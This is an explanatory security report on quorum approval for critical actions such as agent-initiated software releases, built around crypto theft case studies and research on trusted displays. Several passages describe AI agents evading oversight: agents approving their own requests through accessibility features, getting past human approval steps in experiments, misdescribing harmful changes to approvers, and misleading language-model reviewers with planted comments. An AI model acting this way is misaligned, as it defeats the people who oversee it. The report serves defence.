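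No company knows these probabilities for its own signers. The model also treats intrusions as accidents, while a real attacker looks for the easiest route. If one administrator's account gives access to every signer, a competent attacker will target that account.

### What signers usually share

Five people with five keys can still depend on the same few systems.

| What the signers share | What can go wrong for several at once |
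|---|---|
| Employer | A manager, or somebody who impersonates one, can put pressure on every employee who signs |
| Administrator | Whoever has the administrator's account can reset credentials or enrol new keys |
| Device fleet | The software that manages company laptops can install a malicious program on all of them |
| Identity provider | The company's login service can let an intruder in as any of its users |
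| Cloud account | Its owner can copy, change or switch off every server that holds a key or share |
| Wallet or signing software | One malicious update reaches everyone who installs it |
| Hardware vendor | One design flaw affects every device of the same model |

The checks in Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft would not detect any of this. Five colleagues with five passkeys on five laptops would pass them even if one administrator controlled all the laptops.

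Thefts of digital assets show that attackers do pursue such systems. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study for Japan's financial regulator, lists wallets, access controls, cloud key services and signing services among their increasingly frequent targets. It cites figures from the analysis firm TRM Labs for 2025, when 45 attacks on operational infrastructure took $2.2 billion, or 76 per cent of everything stolen in hacks, and 52 attacks on faulty code took $350 million. The theft from the exchange Bybit accounts for $1.46 billion of the infrastructure losses. Without it, the average infrastructure attack took about $17 million instead of $48.5 million, still more than twice the average for faulty code. The infrastructure category includes thefts of single keys, so the figures don't measure how often a threshold failed.

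### Counting the separate takeovers

A company can measure the protection its threshold provides by finding the smallest number of separate compromises that would yield m approvals. With only a few signers, it can do this by hand if it is honest about who has access to what.

1. For each signer, list every person, account, device and program that can use the signer's key or cause it to sign. Include backups, recovery procedures and permissions that nobody uses any more.
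2. Turn the list around. For each item, write down which signers an intruder who controlled it could sign as.
3. Follow the connections. If the administrator's account opens the cloud account, then it also reaches every signer that the cloud account reaches. Continue until there is nothing left to add.
4. Look for a single item that reaches m signers. If there is none, try every pair, then every group of three, and stop at the first group that reaches m. The size of that group is the number of separate takeovers.
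5. Count again whenever a signer, device or permission changes.

Suppose that signers A, B and C of the software company use company laptops, D is an outside auditor with her own phone, and E is an automated reviewer that runs in the company's cloud account. An intruder who takes over the account that manages the laptops can get three signatures, from A, B and C, with that one compromise. If the company gives A a device outside the managed fleet, the laptop account reaches only B and C, and the intruder needs a second takeover to get a third signature. But if the same administrator's login also opens the cloud account, one compromise is again enough, because that login reaches B, C and E.

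Under a 3-of-5 rule, an intruder needs at least two takeovers as long as no single takeover reaches more than two signers. Ensuring that an intruder needs three is much harder, because no takeover may then reach more than one signer. An intruder who gets two signers from one takeover can get the third with a second.

The count treats a well-guarded cloud account and a careless contractor's laptop as equal, but a system that takes two difficult takeovers to defeat may be safer than one that takes three easy ones. The count also depends on the list from the first step, which may be missing items. That list should include any system that can change the executor's list of keys or its threshold, as an item that reaches every signer.

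### Ronin: five validators and one way in

The theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 is a clear case of a single compromise being enough to meet a signing threshold. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held assets that users had deposited on Ethereum, and released them when five of nine validators signed the withdrawal. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, in two transactions. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* put the value at $625 million.

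Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, one short of the threshold. Another belonged to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. Ronin's *Back to Building*, its account of the attack, explains that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help with heavy traffic in November 2021, and Axie DAO gave it permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022, attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee and used that access to reach the company's four validators. They then used the old permission to get the fifth signature from Axie DAO's validator.

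Nominally, an attacker had to defeat five signers run by at least two organisations, but all five could be reached through Sky Mavis's systems. Ronin states in one place that the attackers hacked five private keys and in another that they obtained Axie DAO's signature through a Sky Mavis server. The number of independent compromises is the same either way, because an intruder who can make a key sign doesn't need to steal it. The first step of the method therefore covers who can cause a signature as well as who holds the key.

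Withdrawing the permission would have left the attackers one signature short, so they would have needed to break into another organisation. Better monitoring would have done less to prevent the theft, which took only two transactions, but it would have revealed the loss much sooner. Sky Mavis discovered it six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

Sky Mavis blamed the small number of validators. It immediately raised the threshold to eight of nine and planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. The higher threshold would have stopped this attack, since the attackers had only five signatures. But adding validators would not by itself prevent another. If 11 of 21 validators had to sign, and Sky Mavis ran ten and had permission to sign for one more, the same break-in would succeed.

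Much the same failure can happen with agents. An approver who goes on holiday may let a release program sign in her place, and nobody may remember to cancel this when she returns. Ronin's validators were servers that signed automatically, so whoever controlled them didn't need to deceive anyone. A human approver who must unlock her own phone for each release is harder to compromise from a company network, although an intruder may still be able to mislead her.

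### Multichain: many shares in one account

Outsiders could at least see that one company ran four of Ronin's validators. Multichain, another bridge between blockchains, used a threshold signature, and outsiders had to rely on Multichain's own account of who held the key shares.

Two independent reviews examined the arrangement before the collapse. Lavi_54 and dabar_90 reported in *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment* that 21 nodes each held part of the key and that a majority of 11 had to sign. They noted that members of the Multichain team ran many of the nodes. They also noted that the network had moved users' funds without permission, which suggested that the team strongly influenced it. They still judged that no single entity could steal the money, because that would require 11 nodes and therefore people outside the team.

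A review committee at Uniswap, an exchange that runs on blockchains, was more sceptical. Multichain's team told it that two-thirds of the validators had to sign, which would mean 14 of 21. The committee could not verify this and pointed out that the team could change the rule without anyone noticing. It also could not tell whether different entities ran the validators, and concluded that a very small group might control most of them.

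In July 2023, Multichain announced that Chinese police had taken away its chief executive, Zhaojun, on 21 May. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the statement said that all the node servers ran under his personal cloud account and that nobody else on the team could log on. This was worse than either review had suggested, because one account gave access to every node, whether the rule required 11 nodes or 14.

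On 7 July 2023, somebody moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. This figure comes from the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), in which a customer sued for its losses. The customer argued that Multichain had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control" and had broken that promise. The customer won by default because Multichain did not take part, so the court largely repeated the customer's account and did not decide whether it was true.

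Nobody has publicly established who moved the money. Blockworks' *Multichain’s $130M exploit potentially an inside job* reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis considered an inside job possible. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* says the police had taken Zhaojun's computers, phones and hardware wallets, so several explanations remain open. Whichever is correct, the design was weak because anyone who controlled the cloud account could reach the servers that held the shares and could also stop the honest operators. Multichain's team found that their access to the servers had been revoked. The loss of one person had shut everybody out, even though a threshold should tolerate the loss of a few signers.

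Separate cloud accounts, each controlled by a different operator, would have removed this particular common cause. Outsiders would also have needed a way to check that the accounts were separately controlled, since the signature itself could not show this. Ronin's separate signatures at least let investigators confirm afterwards which five validators had signed.

A software company that splits its deployment key among five servers can easily repeat this mistake. Its engineers may create all five in the same cloud account because the company normally puts its servers there. Splitting the key then protects it against an intruder who breaks into one server, but not against one who breaks into the account. Unlike Multichain's users, though, the company can inspect the accounts that hold its servers.

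### More signers and different signers

Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security. Every additional share is another thing to attack. With a low threshold, an attacker may find it easier to defeat the group than to steal a single key, even if the signers fail independently. For example, if each signer has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, an attacker has about a 5.7 per cent chance of defeating a 2-of-8 rule.

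Brandão and colleagues also give an example of how splitting a secret can add little protection when the parts share an environment. Engineers sometimes divide a secret among several components on one chip to protect it from an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption. That attacker can learn a little about every component at once, so in one scheme with n components, the split may slow the attack only by a factor of about n. The difficulty could grow much faster if the attacker had to defeat each component separately.

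The report is cautious about diversity. It considers hardware security modules or virtual machines of a similar type that differ in operating system or vendor. If it is plausible that attackers compromise them at a constant rate, an analyst can calculate how much it helps to restore compromised machines to a healthy state. That condition matters because a different vendor or operating system does not establish that two products fail separately. They may include the same software library, or the same administrator may manage both. The report is about machines that perform cryptographic operations, so it offers limited guidance on people who share an office and a manager.

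People affect one another in ways that machines do not. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards to a nuclear facility may make it less secure, for three reasons. An added guard can introduce a common failure, for example by being an insider who helps the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which cancels out the benefit.

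Shirking is probably the most serious of these for approvers. Suppose a lone approver, who knows that everything depends on her, approves 10 per cent of malicious releases. Five equally careful approvers under a 3-of-5 rule would let through about 0.9 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But if each relies on the others and approves 25 per cent, the group lets through about 10 per cent, no better than the lone approver. Schrock has the same concern about agents and recommends that companies monitor how quickly approvers sign and how often they refuse.

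Sagan's argument does not show that fewer signers are generally better. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how large it is in a real organisation. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not like redundant machine parts, but pointed out that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible. A threshold is a rule of this kind, but it loses its value if a new signer, or an administrator added with them, gains access to the other signers' systems.

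### Automated reviewers that make the same mistakes

Some companies will give approver slots to language models, which are cheap and answer in seconds. Two of these reviewers may run on separate servers with separate keys and still approve the same bad release, because they misjudge it in the same way. An attacker doesn't have to break into either server and can instead write one misleading comment in the code, which every reviewer will read.

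*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models err together, evaluating more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed.

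The company can't use the 60 per cent figure directly in the threshold calculation, because a reviewer either approves or rejects, so two reviewers that are both wrong always agree. The company needs to know how often the second reviewer approves a malicious release that the first has approved. If each wrongly approves 5 per cent of malicious releases and their errors are independent, both approve 0.25 per cent. If the second misses half of what the first misses, both approve 2.5 per cent, ten times as many. The company can measure this by giving both reviewers the same set of deliberately harmful releases. It should repeat the test when it changes a model, since the models in the 2025 study are no longer current.

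Until it has such a measurement, the company should treat reviewers that run on the same model as one signer in the takeover count. Reviewers from different providers should count for somewhat more, but not as fully separate signers, given the finding about accurate models. A human, or a conventional program that blocks any change to certain files, is more likely to fail in a different way. But a human who reads the model's summary before deciding may repeat its mistake.

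### What separation costs

According to Ronin, Sky Mavis chose a low threshold of five of nine validators because some validators lagged behind the blockchain or got stuck while catching up. Waiting for more of them would have delayed honest withdrawals.

The cost is easy to underestimate. Suppose, again for illustration, that each signer is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

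| Rule | Chance that too few signers are available |
|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% |
| 5-of-7 | 2.6% |
| 8-of-9 | 22.5% |

On these figures, Sky Mavis's emergency change from 5-of-9 to 8-of-9 would have blocked more than one withdrawal in five. A company can accept such delays for a rare, irreversible action, but not for an urgent security fix. Approvers in different organisations and time zones are also less likely to answer within the 900 seconds that Schrock's draft allows by default.

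Separate systems also need separate upkeep. Five approvers on identical laptops need one set of updates and one person who knows how to recover a lost key. If they use three kinds of device from different vendors, someone must follow each vendor's security notices, test the signing software on each kind of device and train the approvers. An outside auditor who approves releases must learn enough about the software to judge them, and will probably charge for the time. If the company neglects this work, it may have several poorly maintained systems that are easier to break into than the one they replaced.

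For most companies, a count of two is therefore a reasonable first target under a 3-of-5 rule. The software company could reach it by cancelling old permissions, taking some approvers' devices out of the managed fleet and giving the cloud account a different administrator. A count of three makes sense mainly for actions so damaging and rare that the company can accept a delay.

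## Can honest approvers be led to sign the wrong action?

A company can give its five signers separate devices and administrators but still have them all read requests on the same web page. An intruder who alters that page doesn't need anyone's key. The page describes a harmless release, and when three honest signers approve it, their devices sign the digest of a malicious one. The executor then receives three valid signatures for the malicious release.

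One altered page can mislead any number of approvers who rely on it. They won't find a discrepancy by comparing notes, because they all see the same false description. Raising the threshold from three to five only adds two people who read the same page. A count of the signers an attacker can reach by taking over a shared display therefore includes everyone who relies on it.

### Bybit: real signatures on a hidden change

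The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in this way in February 2025. The money was in a shared Ethereum account from Safe that required approval from at least three signers, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers prepared transactions on Safe's website and signed them with hardware wallets, small devices that hold a key and use it internally.

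The intruders attacked Bybit through Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* reports that they compromised a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February and used the developer's access to get into Safe's cloud account. On 19 February, they altered the website's code. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* says the altered code acted only on transactions from chosen addresses, including Bybit's, so anyone who tested the site from any other address would have seen it work normally.

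On 21 February, Bybit began what looked like a routine transfer. The web page displayed the transfer the signers expected but sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets. This transaction replaced the program that controlled the account with one the thieves had written. According to Deloitte Tohmatsu's timeline, the signers approved it at 14:11 UTC. By 14:16, the thieves had put Safe's original code back on the website and emptied the account.

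The multisignature contract worked as designed, since it received enough genuine signatures on one exact transaction. Bybit said nobody had compromised its own infrastructure, as CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports. Two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, investigated separately and reached the same conclusions, according to DL News. How the attack began is less certain. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* notes that Safe called its findings preliminary because the intruder had deleted the malware and the command history from the laptop.

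An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers in the Bybit theft approved the transaction without checking the full details on the hardware device. Deloitte Tohmatsu agrees that they did not check enough, but adds that the device could not show the transaction in readable form. It displayed a digest, which could have revealed the fraud only to someone who knew what value to compare it with, and the signers were not necessarily technical people.

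Deloitte Tohmatsu recommends separating the authority to transfer assets from the authority to replace the account's program. If Bybit had done this, signatures from its transfer procedure would not have been valid for replacing the program, whatever the page displayed. The software company can apply the same rule by ensuring that release approvals can never change the executor or its list of approvers.

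### Radiant Capital: the signers' own computers

Bybit's signers relied on a supplier's altered website. At Radiant Capital, a lending service that lost about $50 million in October 2024, intruders compromised the signers' own computers. According to Deloitte Tohmatsu's account, which relies on a secondary source, someone posing as a former contractor sent a developer a document containing malware. Colleagues shared the document, and the malware spread to the computers of the people who handled transfers.

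On 16 October, those computers displayed normal transactions while the hardware wallets received ones that gave away control of Radiant's lending pool. The signers approved the malicious transactions without checking their full contents on the devices. Radiant also seems to have run simulations, which predict a transaction's effect before anyone signs it. But the simulations ran on an infected computer, where malware could give the simulator the harmless version or change the result on the screen.

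Although each signer had a separate computer, the intruders needed only one document, which colleagues passed around, to compromise several of them. Dedicated signing computers that never open attachments would have blocked this route, and a readable display on the hardware wallets might have too.

### Drift: signatures saved for later

Thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. According to Deloitte Tohmatsu, they had posed as a trading firm since the previous autumn, met people connected with Drift at conferences and deposited more than $1 million to appear credible. Between 23 and 30 March, they got members of Drift's Security Council to sign transactions that looked routine but transferred control of the service's administrative key.

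A Solana transaction normally expires soon after somebody signs it. These transactions used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody submits it. Around 26 or 27 March, the council moved to a 2-of-5 rule with no delay before a decision took effect, and the thieves obtained the signatures they needed under the new rule. They submitted the transactions at 16:05 UTC on 1 April, at least two days after the last signature. Over the next two and a half hours, they made 31 withdrawals.

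Drift's council members approved requests without being able to read their full contents, much as Bybit's signers had. But the thieves who targeted Drift could also choose when to use the approvals, and the signers had no reason to watch for a change of administrator days after approving what looked like a routine request.

### What action binding contributes

In all three thefts, each signature was valid for one exact transaction. Action binding stops anyone from changing an action after an approver signs it, but it cannot ensure that the approver knows what the action is.

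Passkeys have the same limitation. A standard passkey signs a challenge, a string that the website or app supplies, without displaying it. The approver's phone may show the website's name and ask for a fingerprint, but it does not describe the release. The approver in Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft also learns about the action from whichever page or app presents the request. Schrock accepts that the signatures do not prove what appeared on the screen or whether the approver understood it.

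*Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) proposes sending a summary of a single action to the approver's own device, where a passkey signs a digest that covers that action. A separate program that the agent cannot control holds the agent's keys and sends the summary. The arrangement is sensible but so far only a design. It works if the program derives the summary from the data that the approver will sign and the approver's device displays the summary faithfully.

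### A display that the agent cannot control

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, analyse approval when an agent has taken over the computer through which a person receives requests. They call a display trusted if the attacker cannot imitate it or draw over it to present a false request. What an approval establishes depends on both the display and the means of answering:

| What the approver uses | What the answer establishes |
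|---|---|
| A physical button, without a trusted display | She agreed to something, but not to which action |
| A physical button with a trusted display | She agreed to the action on that display |
| A physical keypad on which she enters the action herself | She agreed to the action she entered |
| A display that the attacker cannot read, with a one-time code beside the action | She returned the code that belongs to that action |

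In the arrangement with a code, the device generates a random code for each action and displays both. The approver enters the action and its code on her computer, and the device signs only if the code matches the action. An agent that controls the computer can pass on her answer but cannot guess the code for an action she has not approved.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that, in their model, approval can be secure only if the device can show the person something the attacker cannot read, or the person can send the device a message the attacker cannot forge. The device also needs a similarly protected link to the service that acts on the approval. A secure protocol exists whenever both conditions hold.

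A security key without a screen fails this test even if its button and key storage are sound, because the approver has to rely on the computer's screen to see what she is approving. A tap on a phone's touchscreen can also fail, because accessibility features allow software to read other apps' screens and press their buttons. An agent with those permissions could approve its own request. In experiments, Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents often got past a human approval step when they could access the means of approval.

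Some existing hardware meets this requirement. The Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad, displays the action and signs it after the user enters a PIN. Ledger's hardware wallets could do the same with a purpose-built app. Breckenridge and colleagues also built a phone app, Countersign, which uses the phone's secure hardware and a side button or fingerprint. The app still depends on the phone's operating system, and Apple's attestation service does not verify that the operating system is free of tampering.

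A trusted display also has to be readable. Safe's altered website could not change what appeared on the Bybit signers' hardware wallets, but the signers could not interpret what they saw. For a release, the display should use ordinary words to name the build, the target servers and any change to permissions. If all five approvers use the same app, one malicious update can still alter every display, so separate displays require more than one app or type of device.

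### Decoding the action a second time

An approver who doubts the approval page can check the request with different software on another computer. For a release, she could proceed as follows:

1. Export the exact description that her device is about to sign, instead of copying text from the approval page.
2. Decode the description on a computer that has a different administrator and does not use the approval tool's software.
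3. Compute its digest there and compare all of it with the digest on the signing device.
4. Check that the build named in the description matches one that another machine has produced from the reviewed source code.

The comparison must cover the whole digest. If people compare only eight of its 64 hexadecimal characters, an attacker who can vary an unimportant field needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find a malicious action that matches, which is feasible with a computer.

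A second decoding would also have helped SwissBorg, an investment service that lost about $41 million in 2025. SwissBorg asked Kiln, a supplier, for a transaction to release some of its deposited assets. Intruders had altered Kiln's software so that it returned the correct transaction along with a second one that changed who could withdraw the assets. Deloitte Tohmatsu reports that SwissBorg's signers signed without decoding them. The software added the harmful transaction only for balances above a certain amount, so a test with a small balance would have looked normal.

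Releases are harder to check than payments because a payment's amount and recipient fit on a small screen, while a release may contain thousands of changed lines. A decoder can confirm which build the approvers are about to authorise, but not that the build is safe. The fourth step also requires the company to make its builds reproducible, so that the same source code always produces the same bytes. Experts consulted by Deloitte Tohmatsu described a similar difficulty with wallet upgrades, warning that a readable message does not remove the need to understand the new code.

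Not every approver has to perform the full check, as long as anyone who finds a problem can stop the others from signing. Suppose a company requires three signatures and asks its five approvers one after another, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing that a request is false. If the first to notice can halt the process, the attack succeeds only when the first three all miss the problem, which happens 51 per cent of the time. If those who notice merely decline to sign, the attacker can try the remaining approvers, and the chance of collecting three signatures rises to 94 per cent.

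A signed denial can provide this veto, and Schrock's design treats such a denial as final. However, an intruder who controls the service that collects the answers might withhold the denial. The approver should also warn her colleagues through another channel, and the company should treat her warning as a reason to stop.

### Single use, expiry and delay

Drift shows why a valid approval must expire. The executor should reject approvals that have already been used or that have expired according to a clock it can trust. Schrock's 900-second window cannot replace the expiry check because it relies on times written in the records, which somebody could backdate.

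A 15-minute expiry time would have made the March signatures useless on 1 April. The thieves could have tried to collect two new signatures and use them immediately, but they would have had less freedom to prepare the theft around signatures they already held. Deloitte Tohmatsu also suggests a higher threshold, such as 3-of-5 or 4-of-7. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the thieves would have needed to mislead one more person, but the story that had worked on two council members might well have worked on a third.

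A delay before a critical change takes effect is probably more useful against deception, because anybody who reads the submitted action during the delay can compare it with what the approvers thought they had signed. This works only if somebody makes the comparison and has the power to cancel the change. Deloitte Tohmatsu recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours. A long delay is compatible with a short expiry, because the expiry limits the time between signing and submission, and the delay begins after submission.

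An expiry date on approvals would not have protected SwissBorg, because the change its signers approved on 31 August gave the intruders a lasting right to withdraw assets, which they used on 8 September. The company should therefore require stricter approval for new permissions than for single operations, and monitor those permissions after they take effect.

A short window can also rush approvers. If the first person signs before the others have started reading, the third has less than 15 minutes to review the release. The company can avoid this by letting everyone finish reviewing before it asks for the first signature.

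### When the agent describes its own request

In the thefts, an intruder had to break into a website or computer, or win the signers' trust, to mislead them about a transaction. An agent may be able to mislead signers in the course of its normal work, because many approval tools display its explanation of what it wants to do. An agent manipulated by a malicious document could describe a change to the login system as "a routine fix for failing tests". It could also mislead signers by mistake.

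Breckenridge and colleagues found this weakness in an approval package from World, a company that offers proof that a user is human. The published version passes along the agent's own summary as the description of the action. It also fails to check that the proof of approval it receives is for the action the agent requested.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, recommends in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that reviewers see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences along with the proposed action. Reviewers need context, but the reasoning comes from the party whose request they are judging. The same guidance warns against relying on a language model to classify a request's risk if the model has processed the same untrusted content as the request, since that content could cause the model to mark the request as low-risk. Such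 content could also influence a model that writes the summary for approvers.

The company should have a conventional program produce the important part of the description from the data the approvers will sign. For a release, it would list the build, the target servers, the changed files and any new permissions. The agent's explanation can appear underneath, labelled as the agent's. If the agent describes the release as "a routine fix for failing tests" but the changed files include the login system, an approver can see that the explanation is incomplete.

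Approvers may also receive different explanations of the same action. A malicious coordinating service could tell the security lead that a release fixes a bug, and tell the operations lead that the security lead has asked for it urgently. Both would sign the same digest, so both signatures would be valid. Schrock recommends that verifiers flag differences between the records approvers signed. For high-value actions with a fixed signing order, each approver should also see the earlier approvers' decisions.

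These measures would not have exposed the Bybit theft, because an altered page can show everyone the same false description. A verifier cannot detect a difference that appeared only on the screen and not in the signed records. Showing earlier decisions can also make approvers less careful, since one who sees two approvals may assume her colleagues have already checked the action. Asking each approver to record a brief reason before seeing the others' decisions would preserve some independence.

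### More requests than people can review

An agent can produce requests much faster than people can read them. If it makes 200 requests a day and each needs three approvals, the approvers must complete 600 reviews a day. If each of the five approvers can spare an hour a day, they have 30 seconds per review. An agent under an attacker's influence could also hide one harmful request among many ordinary ones, or send it at the end of a long day.

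AWS warns that sending every action to people produces rubber-stamp approvals. It advises companies to let agents read data without approval, require one reviewer for low-risk changes, and set stricter approval requirements for actions such as payments and deletions. Fixed rules should ultimately determine each request's category. If these rules sent only six of the 200 requests to the five approvers, and each request needed three five-minute reviews, the reviews would take 90 minutes in total, or an average of 18 minutes per approver.

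Some tools let a reviewer approve a recurring operation once, then let later matching operations proceed without asking again. AWS accepts this for routine work if the permission covers a specific command or resource and the company can revoke it, but advises against permissions that cover every operation of a given type. If nobody answers a request in time, the operation should normally remain blocked, because otherwise an agent could get it through by asking when no reviewer is available.

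Adding signers does not prevent fatigue, because each may leave the checking to the others, as Sagan feared guards would. Schrock's draft therefore requires companies to reserve quorums for rare actions with serious consequences. It also recommends recording when each approver received, first opened and approved a request. An executor may discount an approval that came very soon after the approver opened the request.

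Such a rule catches hasty approvals more readily than inattentive ones, since an approver can leave the page open for five minutes without reading it. The times also come from the coordinating service, which an intruder may control. Schrock suggests that the operator sign the record so that others can detect later changes, but this would not expose times that were already false when the operator signed.

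Little measured evidence supports this advice. Neither AWS nor Schrock reports an experiment with human approvers. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude rubber-stamping from their model, and Santhanalakshmi Ganesan says that user studies are needed to find out whether people review such prompts carefully. The thefts show that several signers can miss the same deception, but they don't provide a failure rate, because nobody counted the false requests that other signers refused.

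A company can measure how often its approvers catch harmful requests by occasionally sending them harmful test requests, including some in which the approval page and the signing device show different actions. The executor must have a list of these tests so that it never carries one out. Even a perfect result can be misleading, because an approver who misses 14 per cent of harmful requests would still catch 20 in a row about one time in twenty.

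## What if the attacker controls the system that requests signatures or enforces the threshold?

Approvers can block a malicious request only if it reaches them. Several programs between the agent and the production servers carry and classify requests, and collect and count signatures. An intruder who controls one of these programs may be able to deploy a malicious release without deceiving or bribing anyone, and sometimes without any approver knowing.

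### From the agent to the executor

To release code, the agent sends a request to the signing service, the software that applies policy and triggers signing with the keys or key shares. The service checks its policy to determine which rule applies, for example three approvals for a production release and none for a change to a test server. The signers then sign, and the executor checks the result and deploys the code.

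| What the intruder controls | What this makes possible | What can still stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Harmful requests with misleading explanations | The approvers |
| The signing service, when people sign with their own keys | Delaying, withholding or misdescribing requests | Approvers who read the action on a trusted display |
| The signing service, when servers sign automatically | A valid signature on any release | Checks by the servers that hold the shares, or by the executor |
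| The policy check | A production release under the rule for test servers | An executor that works out for itself which rule applies |
| One signer | One of the three signatures | The other signers |
| The executor, or a copy of its credential | Deployment with no signatures at all | Limits in the production servers |

The signing service appears twice because servers that sign every well-formed request don't check whether it should be approved. An intruder who controls the service can therefore get all five servers to sign without breaking into any of them.

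The company can fix this by having each server check the three human approvals before contributing its share. An intruder in the signing service then needs three genuine approvals or control of three servers. But every server then needs its own up-to-date copy of the roster and policy, and if all five run the same checking program, one bug can make them all accept a bad request.

An intruder can bypass a check they don't control by submitting a request at a later stage. Production servers cannot tell the executor from an old maintenance script that has the same credential. The threshold works only if the executor is the sole route to production, so the company should search its scripts, backups and laptops for forgotten credentials.

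### Binance: valid signatures without a stolen key

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the largest crypto theft on record, according to Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. The money was in hot wallets, accounts that stay online so the exchange can pay withdrawals automatically.

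Binance published its initial findings on 3 November. As The Block (2026) summarises them, the attack took months. In June, a wallet engineer downloaded a tampered installer while trying to get an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues. In September, they used a fake job interview to infect another employee's computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over two more engineers' devices. One of those devices had permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run their own program inside Binance's systems, where it could reach the service that signs transactions.

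The trust boundary around this service failed because anyone with permission to deploy a program in the right place could also obtain signatures. A withdrawal from an exchange normally passes a policy check before the system signs it (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026). The thieves' transfers bypassed Binance's standard withdrawal process, according to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*.

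The day after the theft, Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* that it had found no evidence of a private key leak. The analysis firm TRM Labs also concluded that the attackers had compromised the signing system. On Ethereum, the attackers used a signed delegation, which hands control of an account to a program. A single phished signature could explain that delegation, but not the ordinary signed transfers that Binance wallets on nine other blockchains made in the same period. Data from Elliptic, another analysis firm, show that a second Ethereum wallet with its own key also sent the thieves assets worth $174 million.

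The blockchain records alone do not show whether the attackers stole keys or misused the signing service, because either could have produced the same transfers. However, the attackers submitted 50 signed delegations together, and only one took effect, which favours misuse of the service. TRM reads this as a sign that they had limited time or had to go through a request system. A thief who held the key could have signed a new delegation whenever they needed one.

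Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) reports that Binance's hot wallets used multi-party signing, in which several parties share control of a key. Binance has not published how many parties took part or what each checked. Since hot wallets exist to pay customers without waiting for people, the signers were presumably programs. The theft is evidence that splitting a key gives little protection against an intruder who can submit requests to the system that uses it. It is not evidence that a quorum of human approvers failed, because nothing in Binance's account suggests that people were asked to approve the transfers.

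This applies closely to a company that puts shares of its deployment key on five servers and lets them sign whatever the release system submits. Any engineer or agent that can run a program alongside the release system could then get a release signed. It applies much less to a company whose executor checks signatures that people made on their own devices.

How much the AI tool contributed to the attack is unclear. Mynavi News points out that Binance's report does not explain which of the tool's functions the attackers abused, so the tool may have acted as an agent or may only have had wide access. Either way, if an AI tool can reach several engineers' computers, a company should assume that a single takeover of the tool could compromise them all. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls and plans a review by independent experts. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale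 cyberattack* (2026) describes the published conclusions as preliminary.

### Liquid: eleven signatures on a false premise

The attackers at Binance avoided the normal checks, but a bad request can also pass through the checks if they are flawed. On the Liquid network, users exchange bitcoin for tokens and can later exchange the tokens back. A federation holds the bitcoin in a wallet that requires 11 of 15 signatures to release funds. In September 2026, about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, left that wallet in a single transaction. According to Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network*, every part of the transaction carried exactly eleven valid signatures, although the tokens exchanged for the bitcoin should never have existed.

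SideSwap, the service that processed the request, blamed a bug in Elements, the software Liquid runs on. Protos could not determine which bug the attacker had used. Liquid said nobody had compromised the key that authorised the withdrawal request. If that early account is right, all eleven signers accepted the same false record, and a 15-of-15 rule might also have failed.

Blockstream, which largely maintains Elements, accepted the block of transactions that contained the withdrawal, but software run by Mempool.space, a member of the federation, rejected it. Five signers whose software also rejected the block could have stopped the withdrawal by refusing to sign, since only ten signers would have remained. But the disagreement was not an obvious sign of trouble, because the two had also published different reserve figures in January, which Blockstream's co-founder Adam Back had blamed on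 outdated software at Mempool.space.

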